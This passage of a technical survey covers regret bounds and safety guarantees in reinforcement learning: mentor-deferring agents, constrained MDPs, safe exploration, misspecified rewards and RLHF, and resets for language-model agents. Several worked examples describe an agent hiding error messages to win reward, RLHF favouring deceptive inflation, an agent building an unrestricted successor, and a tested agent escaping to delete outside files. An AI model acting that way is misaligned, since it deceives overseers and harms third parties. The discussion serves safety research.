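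In general, the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and $C$ is an unspecified constant. This holds in every run, while Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows a small probability of failure. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are harmful. But each additional bit of complexity doubles the required $L$, which makes the wait for an informative capability bound about 64 times longer.

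The result does not cover events that take a long program to recognize, such as a dangerous combination of hundreds of machine settings with no simple pattern. It also does not cover harms with a precedent. If a mentor switches off the alarm once to test it, the agent may later do so for a bad reason. With a larger $L$, an event must have more precedents before the agent can cause it. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent cannot cause the event before about its 37th occurrence.

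The program must also recognize the event from the record up to and including the agent's action. An explosion appears in the record only after the action that caused it. The agent then immediately hands control to a mentor, but the machine has already been destroyed. The theorem does not rule out the agent taking a familiar action that has a 1% chance of causing the first explosion.

### Limits of the approach

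The agent cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen note that if an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the safety mechanism can prevent the agent from achieving it. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these mentors are safe.

A mentor that is safe on its own may not be safe here, because it takes over in situations that the agent or other mentors have created. The agent might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. Ebtekar and Cohen leave both problems open.

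No computer can run the agent exactly, and no program can always decide whether its expected value has fallen to $-1$. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can recognize quickly makes computation possible in principle, but Ebtekar and Cohen say the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They hope that neural networks already approximate this kind of Bayesian prediction well enough for a practical version. They also say experiments are needed to find out whether any value of $L$ balances safety and performance acceptably.

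Researchers also disagree about whether AIXI is a useful model for safety work. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, 2026) reports that researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, often use AIXI as a negative example because they disagree with its conceptual framework. It names Cohen as an exception. Wyeth specializes in AIXI and acknowledges a possible bias in its favour. One objection is that AIXI treats reward as a quantity to maximize over a single endless interaction, while developers usually train systems on short episodes and choose rewards to convey the behaviour they want.

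## Safety constraints that must hold during learning

A pessimistic agent has to guess which new events might be harmful. A designer who already knows which harm to avoid, and can measure it, can put a limit on it instead. The usual model is the constrained MDP, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward, such as 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. Write $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected total reward and cost of an episode under policy $\pi$. The agent's task is then

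$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the limit.

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 10 per episode at high speed, with 0.2 accidents on average, and 6 at low speed, with none. If the average must not exceed 0.1 accidents per episode, the best policy tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose the speed. It earns 8 and causes 0.1 accidents on average. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, and dynamic programming can find it. Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, notes that constrained problems lack the equation for optimal values that dynamic programming uses, and that they need randomized policies.

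The theorems bound two quantities over $K$ episodes. Reward regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the best policy that respects the safety limit. Cumulative violation is the total amount by which the agent's policies exceed that limit.

### How violations can cancel out

Researchers define cumulative violation in two ways:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau \right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V_c^{\pi_k} - \tau \right]_+,$$

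where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the agent alternates between low and high speed, its episodes cost 0 and 0.2 in turn. Over 1,000 episodes, the signed sum is 0, while the excesses alone add up to 50. Reward regret cancels too, because the agent earns 2 less than the benchmark in one episode and 2 more in the next. Both signed measures are therefore zero, although the agent breaks the limit in every second episode.

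Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one. Still, the expected number of accidents over the 1,000 episodes is 100 whether the agent alternates or tosses a coin. The sum of excesses matters most when different people bear the risk in different episodes. If each episode is a different patient's treatment, alternating exposes every second patient to twice the permitted risk.

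Cancellation occurs in practice because of the way many algorithms enforce the limit. A primal-dual algorithm maximizes reward minus a penalty for each unit of cost, and raises the penalty whenever the cost exceeds the limit. In the example, high speed is the better choice when the penalty is below 20 per accident, and low speed is better when it is above 20. An agent that always makes the better choice therefore switches between the two speeds as the penalty rises and falls. Its average behaviour approaches the optimum even though its individual policies do not.

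Müller and colleagues dampen these swings by adding a small reward for randomness and a term that pulls the penalty weight towards zero. They prove that reward regret and violation, counting only the positive terms in each, both grow no faster than $K^{0.93}$. In their simulations on a small random environment, the standard algorithm kept breaking the limit, while theirs stabilised. But they chose its settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

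The rate of $K^{0.93}$ is barely sublinear. Ignoring constants, the average excess falls to 0.1 per episode only after about 190 trillion episodes, compared with 100 episodes at a rate of $\sqrt{K}$. Methods based on linear programming had already reached $\sqrt{K}$, but they need more computation. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) gives an efficient primal-dual algorithm that achieves the same rate.

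A bound on the sum of excesses also bounds the number of episodes that exceed the safety limit by a given amount. If the sum is at most 1,000 over a million episodes, no more than 10,000 of them can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound on the signed sum does not restrict this number, because episodes below the limit can offset those above it.

### Exploring from a known safe policy

To respect the limit from the first episode, the agent needs some prior knowledge. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent knows a policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below the limit $\tau$. This policy may simply do nothing. Its safety margin is $d = \tau - c^0$.

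Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Before each episode, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from its data. The statistical error for a state–action pair that it has tried $n$ times at a given step is about $\beta = \sqrt{Z/n}$, where $Z$ is a logarithm.
2. It adds $(1 + HS)\beta$ to each estimated cost. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself, and $HS$ covers the effect of errors in the transition probabilities.
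3. It adds a larger bonus to each estimated reward, namely $\beta$ times $(1 + HS)(1 + 4H/d)$, up to a small correction.
4. If the pessimistic cost of $\pi^0$ is at least halfway from $c^0$ to the limit, it plays $\pi^0$. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward, which it finds by linear programming.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the pessimistic cost of every policy is at least its true cost, so the agent never plays a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

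The reward bonus must be larger because pessimism can exclude the best policy. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the best policy's true cost is exactly 0.1, but its pessimistic cost is 0.15. If $\pi^0$ has a pessimistic cost of 0.04, the agent may follow the best policy with a probability of at most about 55% and must otherwise follow $\pi^0$. The bonus must make up for the reward that this mixture loses, or the optimism argument fails. With a smaller margin, the same error in the costs forces the agent to use $\pi^0$ more often, which is why the bonus contains $H/d$. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same factor in its proof.

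For margins of at most 1, the regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{d} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{d^2}.$$

The second term comes largely from the opening phase, in which the agent plays only $\pi^0$. That phase lasts up to about $H^4S^3A/d^2$ episodes. In the earlier example with 20 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, the limit is 6.4 billion episodes for a margin of 1 and 640 billion for a margin of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

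Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for an agent that knows only the cost of some safe policy, not the policy itself. Its total violation stays below a constant however many episodes it runs. But this total is a signed sum, and the algorithm tightens the limit by a shrinking amount so that later episodes below the limit offset earlier violations.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) counts only the excesses over the limit and allows rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes. Its algorithm, S-OPS, explores by mixing new policies with $\pi^0$. Suppose $\pi^0$ causes no accidents, the limit is an average of 0.1 accidents per episode, and the agent knows only that a new policy causes at most one accident per episode. The agent can then play the new policy with a probability of up to 10%. If $\pi^0$ already causes 0.09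 accidents per episode on average, this falls to 1.1%, so learning is much slower.

This method keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit, but only as calculated before the random draw of a policy. If the draw selects the new policy, the expected cost of that episode may be far above the limit.

### What safety costs in regret

The margin of the known policy $\pi^0$ may be much smaller than $\rho$, the largest margin that any policy achieves. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) therefore gives an algorithm, MA-OPS, that first searches for a safer starting policy. The search stops once a pessimistic estimate of a candidate's margin is at least half an optimistic estimate of $\rho$, and MA-OPS then runs S-OPS from that candidate. During the search, it mixes candidates with $\pi^0$ so that every episode respects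 the limit.

The table shows how the rates depend on $K$ and the margins when the margins are below 1, omitting other factors. The last column counts only excesses.

| Algorithm | Needs a known safe policy | Reward regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | No | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | Yes | $\sqrt{K}/d + 1/d^2$ | 0 |
| CV-OPS, a version of S-OPS (2024) | No | $\sqrt{K}/\rho^2 + 1/\rho^4$ | $1/\rho^4$ |
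| MA-OPS (2026) | Yes | $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$ | 0 |

For a million episodes with $d = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the leading term for OptPess-LP is a million, while the two terms for MA-OPS add up to 20,000. The violation of CV-OPS is constant but can be large. With $\rho = 0.1$ it is 10,000, which is more than $\sqrt{K}$ until $K$ reaches 100 million.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that respects the limit in every episode can improve on the rate of MA-OPS, apart from logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for $\rho$ up to 1/8 and at least $1/(d\rho)$ episodes. Each term has its own argument:

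- Suppose the cost of the most rewarding action is either exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt{K}$ above it. The agent cannot reliably tell these cases apart within $K$ episodes. To be safe in the second case, it must choose less rewarding actions with a probability of about $1/(\rho\sqrt{K})$ in each episode. In the first case, this caution is unnecessary and adds about $\sqrt{K}/\rho$ to the regret.
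- Suppose one of two attractive actions is safe and the other is not, but the agent does not know which. With a margin of $d$, it can try them in only about $d/\rho$ of its episodes. Each trial gives evidence of order $\rho^2$, measured by KL divergence, so it needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to find out.

An agent needs fewer episodes to learn if its policy may slightly exceed the safety limit, or if only the final policy must respect it. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy that slightly exceeds the limit in about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, the same as without a constraint. If the final policy must respect the limit exactly, the agent needs $H^2/\rho^2$ times as many episodes, which is 40,000 times as many for $H = 20$ steps and $\rho = 0.1$. In both cases, the agent may use unsafe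 policies while it learns.

Regret bounds with constraints also exist for other settings. For one unbroken run, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) bounds both regret and constraint violation at a rate of $\sqrt{T}$. For large state spaces, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) bounds both at a rate of $K^{3/4}$, without depending on the number of states. But its algorithm uses $2H + 1$ episodes per round, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and the violation excludes the costs of the $2H$ auxiliary episodes. With $H = 20$, that excludes 40 of every 41 episodes.

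### Accidents within the limit

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it. In the example with two speeds, an agent with zero violation still causes an average of 100 accidents in 1,000 episodes.

Sublinear violation can allow many more accidents than the limit itself. Suppose each accident is a fatal crash, the limit is one crash per 10,000 episodes, and the excesses add up to $\sqrt{K}$:

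| Episodes | Expected crashes within the limit | Additional crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

As with sublinear regret, the average excess goes to zero while the total keeps growing.

A designer could instead set the limit low enough to make even one crash unlikely. A limit of one crash per 100 million episodes keeps the probability of a crash below 1% over a million episodes. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy's margin can exceed $10^{-8}$ under this limit. With that margin, the $\sqrt{K}/\rho$ term in Zuo and Stradi's bound stays above $K$ until $10^{16}$ episodes, by which time the limit allows 100 million crashes. A bound that used the low variance of rare events might become informative sooner.

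Some papers require every action to be safe, so the agent cannot try an untested one even with a small probability. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that regret is then linear if data from known safe actions can never show that a better action is safe. Even when learning is possible, requiring safety at every step can increase regret. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) proves a lower bound on regret with a term of order $H$ divided by the square of the safety margin.

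### Keeping a way back

The episodic theorems also rely on the reset. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) studies agents that have no reset and could get stuck. It calls an exploration policy $\delta$-safe if an agent recalled at a random time would get back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$, so a higher $\delta$ means more safety. The probability is averaged over the environments the agent considers possible, and the same return policy must be used in all of them. An agent can therefore know that a way home exists and still have only an even chance of returning, for example if one of two corridors leads home, the other leads into a pit, and it doesn't know which is which.

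Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent first computes a lower bound on the probability of returning from each state. It then solves a constrained MDP, maximizing its exploration bonuses while keeping the average of these bounds above $\delta$.

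The lower limit has to account for what the agent doesn't know. Suppose a passage is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise blocked forever. An agent that planned with average transition probabilities would treat each attempt as a fresh 80% chance and expect to get through eventually. Moldovan and Abbeel subtract a penalty for each attempt, here $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. With 1.25 attempts on average, the computed probability of returning is $1 - 1.25 \times 0.32 = 0.6$. This is below the true value of 0.8, so the agent is more cautious than necessary.

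They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The table shows how much 15,000 steps reduced the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
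| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover constrained to have a 98% chance of return, but whose plans used average transition probabilities, did equally badly. The safety constraint therefore improved exploration in this experiment, although requiring a lower probability of return improved it further. The Mars results come from a single area, but the constraint also helped in randomly generated grid worlds.

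The guarantee depends on the agent's beliefs about the terrain and does not cover the whole expedition. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home, so the risks can add up. If each of 50 moves had an independent 2% chance of cutting off the way back, the rover would have only a 36% chance of being able to return to its starting point.

An agent that can return to where it started may still pass through unsafe states, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires both a safe next state and a safe route back. In a smaller Mars simulation, this method explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. A version that checked only whether the next state was safe soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

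## Low regret on the wrong reward

A regret bound applies to the reward the agent receives, and the theorems so far all assume that this reward measures what people want. If it doesn't, an agent with lower regret can do more harm.

Suppose an agent maintains a computer system and its supervisor sees only the error log. When a fault occurs, the agent can try to repair it, which works 80% of the time, or hide the error message, which leaves the fault in place. The supervisor gives a reward of 1 whenever the log is clean, so repairing earns 0.8 on average and hiding earns 1. Over a million faults, UCB1 attempts at most about 2,800 repairs on average, so it fixes at most about 2,200 faults. An agent that chooses by coin toss fixes about 400,000, although its regret on this reward is far higher.

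### When a small error causes a large loss

Designers who cannot write down a reward often train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an action, and then optimize the agent against its predictions. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study what they call an error-regret mismatch: the reward model has a low error on the data distribution, but optimizing it produces a policy with large regret under the true reward. A choice between two actions is enough to show this:

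| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The mean error is only 0.001 because the model's reward for A is exactly correct and B rarely appears in the data. The policy that maximizes the learned reward always picks B and loses 0.9 on every step. Fluri and colleagues identify this change of distribution during optimization as the main source of the mismatch.

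A sufficiently low expected error in the reward provably guarantees low worst-case regret. To see why for a single choice, suppose every action makes up at least a share $q$ of the data and the mean error is $\varepsilon$. The errors on the best action and the chosen one then add up to at most $\varepsilon/q$, and the agent cannot lose more than that sum. With $q = 0.001$, a mean error of 0.001 guarantees only that the loss is at most 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the mean error must be at most 0.0001.

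The paper also proves that for any fixed expected error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret despite that error. If the designer requires an error of one in a million, the same failure occurs when B makes up one in a million of the data. The two results are compatible because how low the error must be to guarantee low regret depends on the data distribution.

The simple bound is useless for a language model because the rarest of the $10^{400}$ possible 100-word passages has a probability of at most $10^{-400}$, and the mean error would have to be even smaller for the bound to be useful. A reward model that generalizes well from similar passages could do much better, but a low average error on the data does not show that the model generalizes well.

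A more precise bound considers where a particular policy goes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the learned reward misjudges the value of a policy $\pi$ by at most

$$C(\pi) \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the training data}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{D(a)}},$$

where $D(a)$ is the share of action $a$ in the training data. For the policy that always picks B, $C$ is 31.6 and the root of the mean squared error is 0.0316. Their product is 1, which is exactly how much the model overestimates this policy.

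With a language model, the sum runs over pairs of prompts and responses, so a change in the prompts also affects $C$. If 1% of the training prompts are medical but half of the prompts in use are, that difference alone makes $C$ about 5. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, scoring more of the agent's responses with the same reward model reduces the sampling error but not this error.

### Staying close to a reference policy

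Developers of language models commonly limit the change of distribution with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The agent then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[R(a)] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta R(a)}$. A small $\eta$ means a strong penalty. If the reference policy chooses A and B as often as they occur in the data, optimizing the learned reward gives:

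| $\eta$ | Probability of B | Loss in true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27% | 0.002 |
| 50 | 13% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.86 |

A strong penalty prevents the failure, but only by making the agent largely ignore the reward model's predictions about rare actions. With $\eta = 10$, the agent would choose B only 0.27% of the time even if B's true reward were 1. Fluri and colleagues show that problems similar to the original mismatch persist under regularization.

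How well the penalty works also depends on how large the rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards without an upper limit. If the reward error is light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty leads to more useful policies. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference policy.

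Suppose the reference policy gives one response in a million whose learned reward is 1,000 too high. Raising that response's probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average learned reward, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08. The agent therefore gains a lot of learned reward for a small penalty, with 99% of its behaviour unchanged. When Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models, the errors looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

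### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare two responses to a prompt instead of scoring each one, because comparing is easier. To recover a reward from these choices, most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, write it as

$$P(a_1 \text{ preferred to } a_2) = \frac{e^{R(a_1)}}{e^{R(a_1)} + e^{R(a_2)}}.$$

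A response with a reward of 0.9 therefore beats one with a reward of 0.4 in 62% of comparisons. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst possible response still beats the best one 27% of the time. The model allows a lot of noise, but the noise has to follow this formula.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the choices unchanged. If both responses are harmful, the comparison shows which is less harmful, but not that the agent should have given neither.

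The Bradley–Terry model also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Wu and colleagues therefore also analyse a general preference model without rewards. In that model, regret depends on how well the agent's policy does against the policy that is hardest for it to beat.

When people compare two responses each round, both should be good. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) uses dueling regret, the gap between the best policy's reward and the average reward of the two policies the agent plays. It proves that an agent cannot achieve low dueling regret by maximizing the comparison signal alone, because the clearest wins come from pairing a good response with a terrible one. If the best possible reward is 0.9 and the two responses earn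 0.9 and 0, regret keeps growing by 0.45 per round.

An algorithm can pick both policies from those that could still be optimal, and play the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. This generalizes a method from *Dueling RL* (2021), whose regret proof ends with the same potential argument as the proof for linear MDPs.

### Logarithmic regret and its benchmark

With a KL penalty, regret can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimistic agent has regret of order

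$$\eta\, d \ln(NT/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and $d$ is their eluder dimension, which itself grows at most logarithmically with $T$ in standard cases such as the bandit. The feedback consists of numerical rewards. The prompts must come from a fixed distribution.

The improvement comes from the penalty in the regularized objective. With it, a small error in the estimated rewards shifts the policy only slightly, and near the optimum a slight shift has little effect on $J$. Without the penalty, the same error can make the agent switch entirely to a worse action, so the loss can be as large as the error. Zhao and colleagues show that the expected loss in a round is at most $4\eta$ times the average squared exploration bonus. In a bandit, the bonus shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and its square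 as $1/n$, so the bound on the total loss grows logarithmically over the run.

Wu and colleagues obtain a similar bound from Bradley–Terry comparisons. In each round, their agent does the following:

1. It draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. A person chooses between them.
3. The agent fits the reward function that makes all the choices so far most likely, and adopts the regularized optimum for it.

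The agent needs no exploration bonus because the penalty keeps every action's probability at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. But the bound contains a factor of $e^{\eta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\eta = 10$. In the paper's simulations with six actions and $\eta = 1$, the agent had slightly higher regret than agents with a bonus.

These agents can correct the error in the A and B example because they get new feedback on their own choices. If an agent tries B a few times and people rate it truthfully, the learned reward for B falls. But the agent still has to try B, which is unsafe if B leads to a trap.

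The logarithmic bound compares the agent with the regularized optimum, which may be far from the best policy. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each action half the time, and $\eta = 1$. The regularized optimum picks the better action only 73% of the time. An agent that follows it has zero regularized regret but earns about 269,000 less ordinary reward than the best policy over a million steps.

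The definition of $J$ implies a general relation between the two kinds of regret. If $a^{*}$ is the best action, then on each step

$$\text{ordinary regret} \;\le\; \text{regularized regret} + \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^{*})}.$$

The last term is large if the penalty is strong or the reference policy rarely takes the best action. A larger $\eta$ reduces it but slows learning. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a bandit with $A$ arms has a regularized regret of order $\eta A (\ln T)^2$ when $\eta$ is below $\sqrt{T/A}$. For larger $\eta$, the rate is $\sqrt{AT}$, as in an ordinary bandit.

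To keep the last term from adding more than about $\sqrt{AT}$ over the whole run, $\eta$ has to be near $\sqrt{T/A}$, and at that value the logarithmic advantage is gone. The faster rate therefore does not mean the agent finds the best policy sooner. It may still be the relevant rate for developers who want the agent to keep its existing abilities, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues give for using the penalty.

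*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the true reward is among the candidates. For single-step choices, it measures the best candidate by its largest error on any prompt and response, so a low average error is not enough. Its main guarantees also require the designer to know the size of this error in advance.

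### What people cannot see

People's ratings can depend on more than the agent observes. Kausik and colleagues model a person reading a text as having internal states, such as confusion or growing confidence, that depend on everything read so far and affect the feedback. An agent that ignores the history can have linear regret. Suppose half the users first say they are beginners and half say they are experts, and all then ask the same question. An agent that looks only at the question gives the wrong kind of answer half the time, however long it learns.

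Kausik and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes for an optimistic agent that takes the history into account. They assume that the history determines the internal state through an unknown rule from a known class, and that the true rewards and transition probabilities also belong to known classes.

Feedback during an episode can make learning much easier. For a combination lock with six digits and ten options for each, the measure of difficulty is 10 if the agent can hear a click after each correct digit. If it gets feedback only at the end, the measure is about a million, and every algorithm has regret of at least order $1{,}000\sqrt{T}$.

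In this model, the person's satisfaction is still the right goal, even though the agent cannot observe it directly. The problem is more serious if the person does not see what happened, like the supervisor who has only the error log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that standard RLHF then favours policies whose results look best to the person. If such a policy is worse than the true optimum, it must involve deceptive inflation, where the agent makes its results look better than they are, or overjustification, where it gives up real reward to make a good impression, or both.

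False beliefs about the agent can also distort feedback. A person might approve of a route close to a cliff because they believe the agent will steer perfectly after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their stated preferences.

### Noisy feedback and wrong feedback

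A regret bound can cover the cost of learning a reward from noisy feedback, as long as the feedback is informative on average. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* separates this cost from the effect of systematic errors. Suppose $M$ people compare two runs in each of $K$ episodes, and $\omega$ limits how far each person's choice probabilities deviate in total from those of an ideal judge. The best possible regret is then of order

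$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

up to logarithmic factors. With a million episodes and no systematic error, going from 1 person to 100 reduces the rate from 1,000 to 100. But if everyone's choice probabilities are off by one percentage point in every episode, $\omega$ is 10,000. The guarantee then allows an average loss of about 0.01 per episode forever, however many people take part.

An agent that treats biased feedback as unbiased can do much worse. In one of the paper's examples, its regret is of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to a maximum of $K$. For a million episodes, 100 people and $\omega = 100$, that is 100,000, compared with 200 at the best possible rate.

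If the feedback is the same whether an action is good or bad, no algorithm can learn the difference. Suppose the agent that maintains the computer system doesn't know whether its second option hides faults or fixes them every time. The log is clean in both cases, so the supervisor's feedback is identical. If the agent uses the second option for a share $x$ of the faults, it loses $0.8x$ per fault in the first case and $0.2(1-x)$ in the second. The larger loss is at least 0.16 for every $x$, so any algorithm has linear regret in at least one case.

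A pessimistic agent would always attempt a repair, which limits the loss to 0.2 per fault but leaves the question unanswered. A hundred more supervisors reading the same log would not answer it either, but one inspection of the system itself after the agent had used the second option would be enough.

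## Whether the assumptions hold for learning systems in use

The theorems describe agents that count visits, compute bonuses and plan exactly, but most learning systems in use work differently. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the estimated values, and training adjusts the network by trial and error. In a language-model agent, a large language model reads the task and the results of its earlier actions, then writes the next action. Such an agent can learn during a task because its text input grows, even if the network doesn't change.

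### Whether a reset undoes everything

Deep reinforcement learning in a video game or simulator satisfies the reset assumption, because the software can restore the starting state exactly. Developers who test language-model agents try to get the same effect by running them on computers they can wipe afterwards. This works only if the agent cannot affect anything outside those computers.

Suppose an agent under test finds a way onto the internet and deletes files on another company's server. An episodic bound would count at most $H$ units of regret for that episode, and it is valid only if the environment resets before the next one. But wiping the testers' machines does not undo the harm to the other company, and the reward in the test may not reflect that harm. If each episode has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of affecting an outside system, the chance of at least one such failure in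 10,000 episodes is about 63%. Testers who rely on an episodic bound therefore need separate evidence that the test is isolated.

### Environments that change

Unlike a simulator, which can stay fixed, many real environments change over time. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) lists treatment planning, inventory management and traffic control as examples.

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) measures how well language-model agents that operate websites perform when a site changes. The agents learned reusable skills on one version of a site, then attempted the same tasks on another version, with the same criteria for success. The benchmark has 355 tasks on private copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress. One learning method succeeded 54% of the time on the original sites and 42% on the changed ones. When pop-up windows also blocked the page, these rates fell to 24%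 and 16%.

In a changing environment, there may be no single best policy to compare with. Murphy describes the usual replacement, dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best policy at each moment. For an MDP that changes $\ell$ times, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 on a schedule and obtain regret of order

$$\ell^{1/3}\, T^{2/3} D S \sqrt{A}.$$

A simplified schedule that restarts the algorithm every $\tau$ steps explains the exponents. Each of the $T/\tau$ phases adds about $DS\sqrt{A\tau}$ regret, for a total of about $DST\sqrt{A/\tau}$. After a change, the agent may perform badly until the next restart, so the changes add at most about $\ell\tau$. If we ignore $D$, $S$ and $A$, the two terms are equal when $\tau$ is near $(T/\ell)^{2/3}$, and each is then about $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

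*Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) states this bound with its constant, 65. In the workshop example, where the diameter is 20, allowing for a single change raises the number of steps before the bound becomes informative from 180 million to about 69 trillion.

Every change also counts equally in the bound, however small. Suppose the machine ages, so that the probability of a worn machine breaking rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.6 over a million steps. That is about a million changes, and with $\ell = T$ the bound is linear in $T$. Ortner and colleagues replace $\ell$ with the total variation $V$, which sums, over all steps, the largest change in any mean reward and the largest change in the transition probabilities of any state–action pair. Here $V$ is only 0.2, because the probability of breaking rises by 0.1 and the probability of staying worn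 falls by 0.1. The regret rate becomes $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}DS\sqrt{A}$, but the designer has to know $V$ in advance. The basic bound in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also requires knowing the variation in advance.

If the environment keeps changing at a steady pace, $V$ grows in proportion to $T$ and so does the bound. Better algorithms cannot fix this. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that with $N$ abrupt changes over $K$ episodes, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3NK}$ in some environment. There are about $N$ stretches between changes, and each lasts about $K/N$ episodes and adds regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K/N}$. With 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode and a change every 200,000 episodes, the agent would lose about 2 units of reward per episode, ignoring constants, which is 10% of the maximum, for as long as the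 changes continue.

### Detecting a change

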